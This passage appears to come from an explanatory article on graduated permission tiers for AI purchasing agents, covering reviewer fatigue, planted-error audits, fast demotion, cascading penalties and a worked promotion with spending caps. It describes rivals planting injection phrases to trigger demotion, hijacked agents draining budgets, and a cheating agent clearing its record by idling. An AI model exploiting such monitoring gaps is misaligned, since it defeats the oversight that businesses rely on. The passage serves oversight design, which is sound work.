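The best objection to human approval is approval fatigue. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate may mean either that the agent is good or that the reviewer has stopped checking. They recommend occasionally planting errors to see whether the reviewer finds them. The share found can also be used to estimate the agent's true error rate. If a buyer corrects 2 per cent of proposals but finds only a quarter of the planted errors, the true rate is probably nearer 8 per cent.

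However, promotions come up only once every few months, so deciding on them is little work for the wholesaler and unlikely to cause much fatigue. Tomašev and colleagues suggest similarly dividing permissions by stakes. Agents with good reputations would hold standing permissions for routine, reversible work, while access to critical systems would last only as long as the task and might need a person's approval.

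### Lowering a tier

A demotion usually needs to be faster than a promotion. In the Ericsson design, a trusted tool is monitored for at least 24 hours before it loses the power to make changes, and for at least another four hours before it can lose all access. The delay protects a phone network from losing a useful tool over a brief fault. It would be too long for the quoting agent, which could spend its whole limit within hours. An operator can skip the waits by changing the thresholds, but the wholesaler would do better to demote the agent first and investigate afterwards.

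However, attackers can exploit instant demotion. The AWS system lowers an agent's tier when it detects an injection, partly by looking for known phrases. If the wholesaler did the same, a rival supplier could get the quoting agent demoted by planting such a phrase where the agent would copy it into a quote. Sharma and colleagues note that vendors also have an incentive to exaggerate faults in competitors' tools and play down their own, a problem their design doesn't solve. A person should therefore promptly review any automatic demotion, and the wholesaler should give little weight to complaints from rivals that it can't verify.

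A demotion may also affect agents that relied on the one at fault. In the Ericsson design, a tool that directly depends on a failing one loses half as many points as the failing tool, the next in line loses a quarter as many, and the effect stops after three steps. In 200 simulated runs, this caught 91.7 per cent of the tools that had gone wrong, but nearly a third of the tools it flagged were sound. It is unclear how often tools were wrongly demoted overall. The paper reports no unnecessary revocations, but one of its tables shows that 1.8 per cent of tools reached revocation spuriously. The two figures may rest on different definitions.

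The wholesaler could use the same idea for vouching, so that an agent that vouched for a cheat loses part of its own standing.

An agent's tier should also drop while it is idle, because a good record goes out of date. Under the windows of 100 operations and 50 actions, an agent that does nothing for a year keeps the same record. The Ericsson score can even improve while an agent is idle, as old penalties fade. The wholesaler could instead halve the weight of past clean orders every three months. A record of 100 would then fall below the required weight of 48 after a little over three months without new orders. Violations should fade more slowly, or an agent that cheated could clear its record by waiting.

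### The supplier's request

Suppose the supplier now asks for the ordering tier. Over four months, the agent has proposed 130 orders, none above 400 euros. The buyer corrected three of the first 30 and none of the last 100. The purchasing manager also planted 20 wrong proposals during that time, and the buyer caught 16.

A hundred clean proposals give a lower bound of 97.1 per cent on the agent's accuracy, or at most 2.9 errors in 100. Because the buyer catches only 80 per cent of errors, the manager should raise that error rate to about 3.7 in 100. Checking an order takes about 1 euro of the buyer's time, so even at this pessimistic rate, skipping the check is cheaper if a bad order costs less than about 27 euros to fix. A few unwanted cases of lemonade that can go back on the next lorry may fall below that limit, but an order for 4,000 euros probably does not.

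The record therefore supports a promotion for small orders only. The manager confirms that the supplier is a registered company with no sign of financial trouble, and that the wholesaler could bear to lose 5,000 euros to a hijacker. She then moves the agent to the ordering tier on these terms:

- The agent may place orders of up to 400 euros, with at most 1,000 euros a day and 5,000 euros in total.
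- A buyer approves anything larger.
- A buyer checks one order in ten, chosen at random, and sees a daily summary of the rest.
- The tier ends after three months unless the manager renews it.
- If the supplier changes the agent's model or instructions, the agent returns to the middle tier and the count starts again.
- If the agent asks for forbidden data or orders the invented product, the system suspends its access until the manager has reviewed the case.

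The random checks continue to add to the agent's record once it places orders on its own, when nobody would otherwise look at most of its work. With the daily limit, a hijacker would need at least five days to spend the full 5,000 euros, so the buyer would have several summaries in which to notice the hijacking.

If an agent had the same record but the wholesaler couldn't verify its developer's identity, the manager should set the total at 2,000 euros or ask for a deposit.
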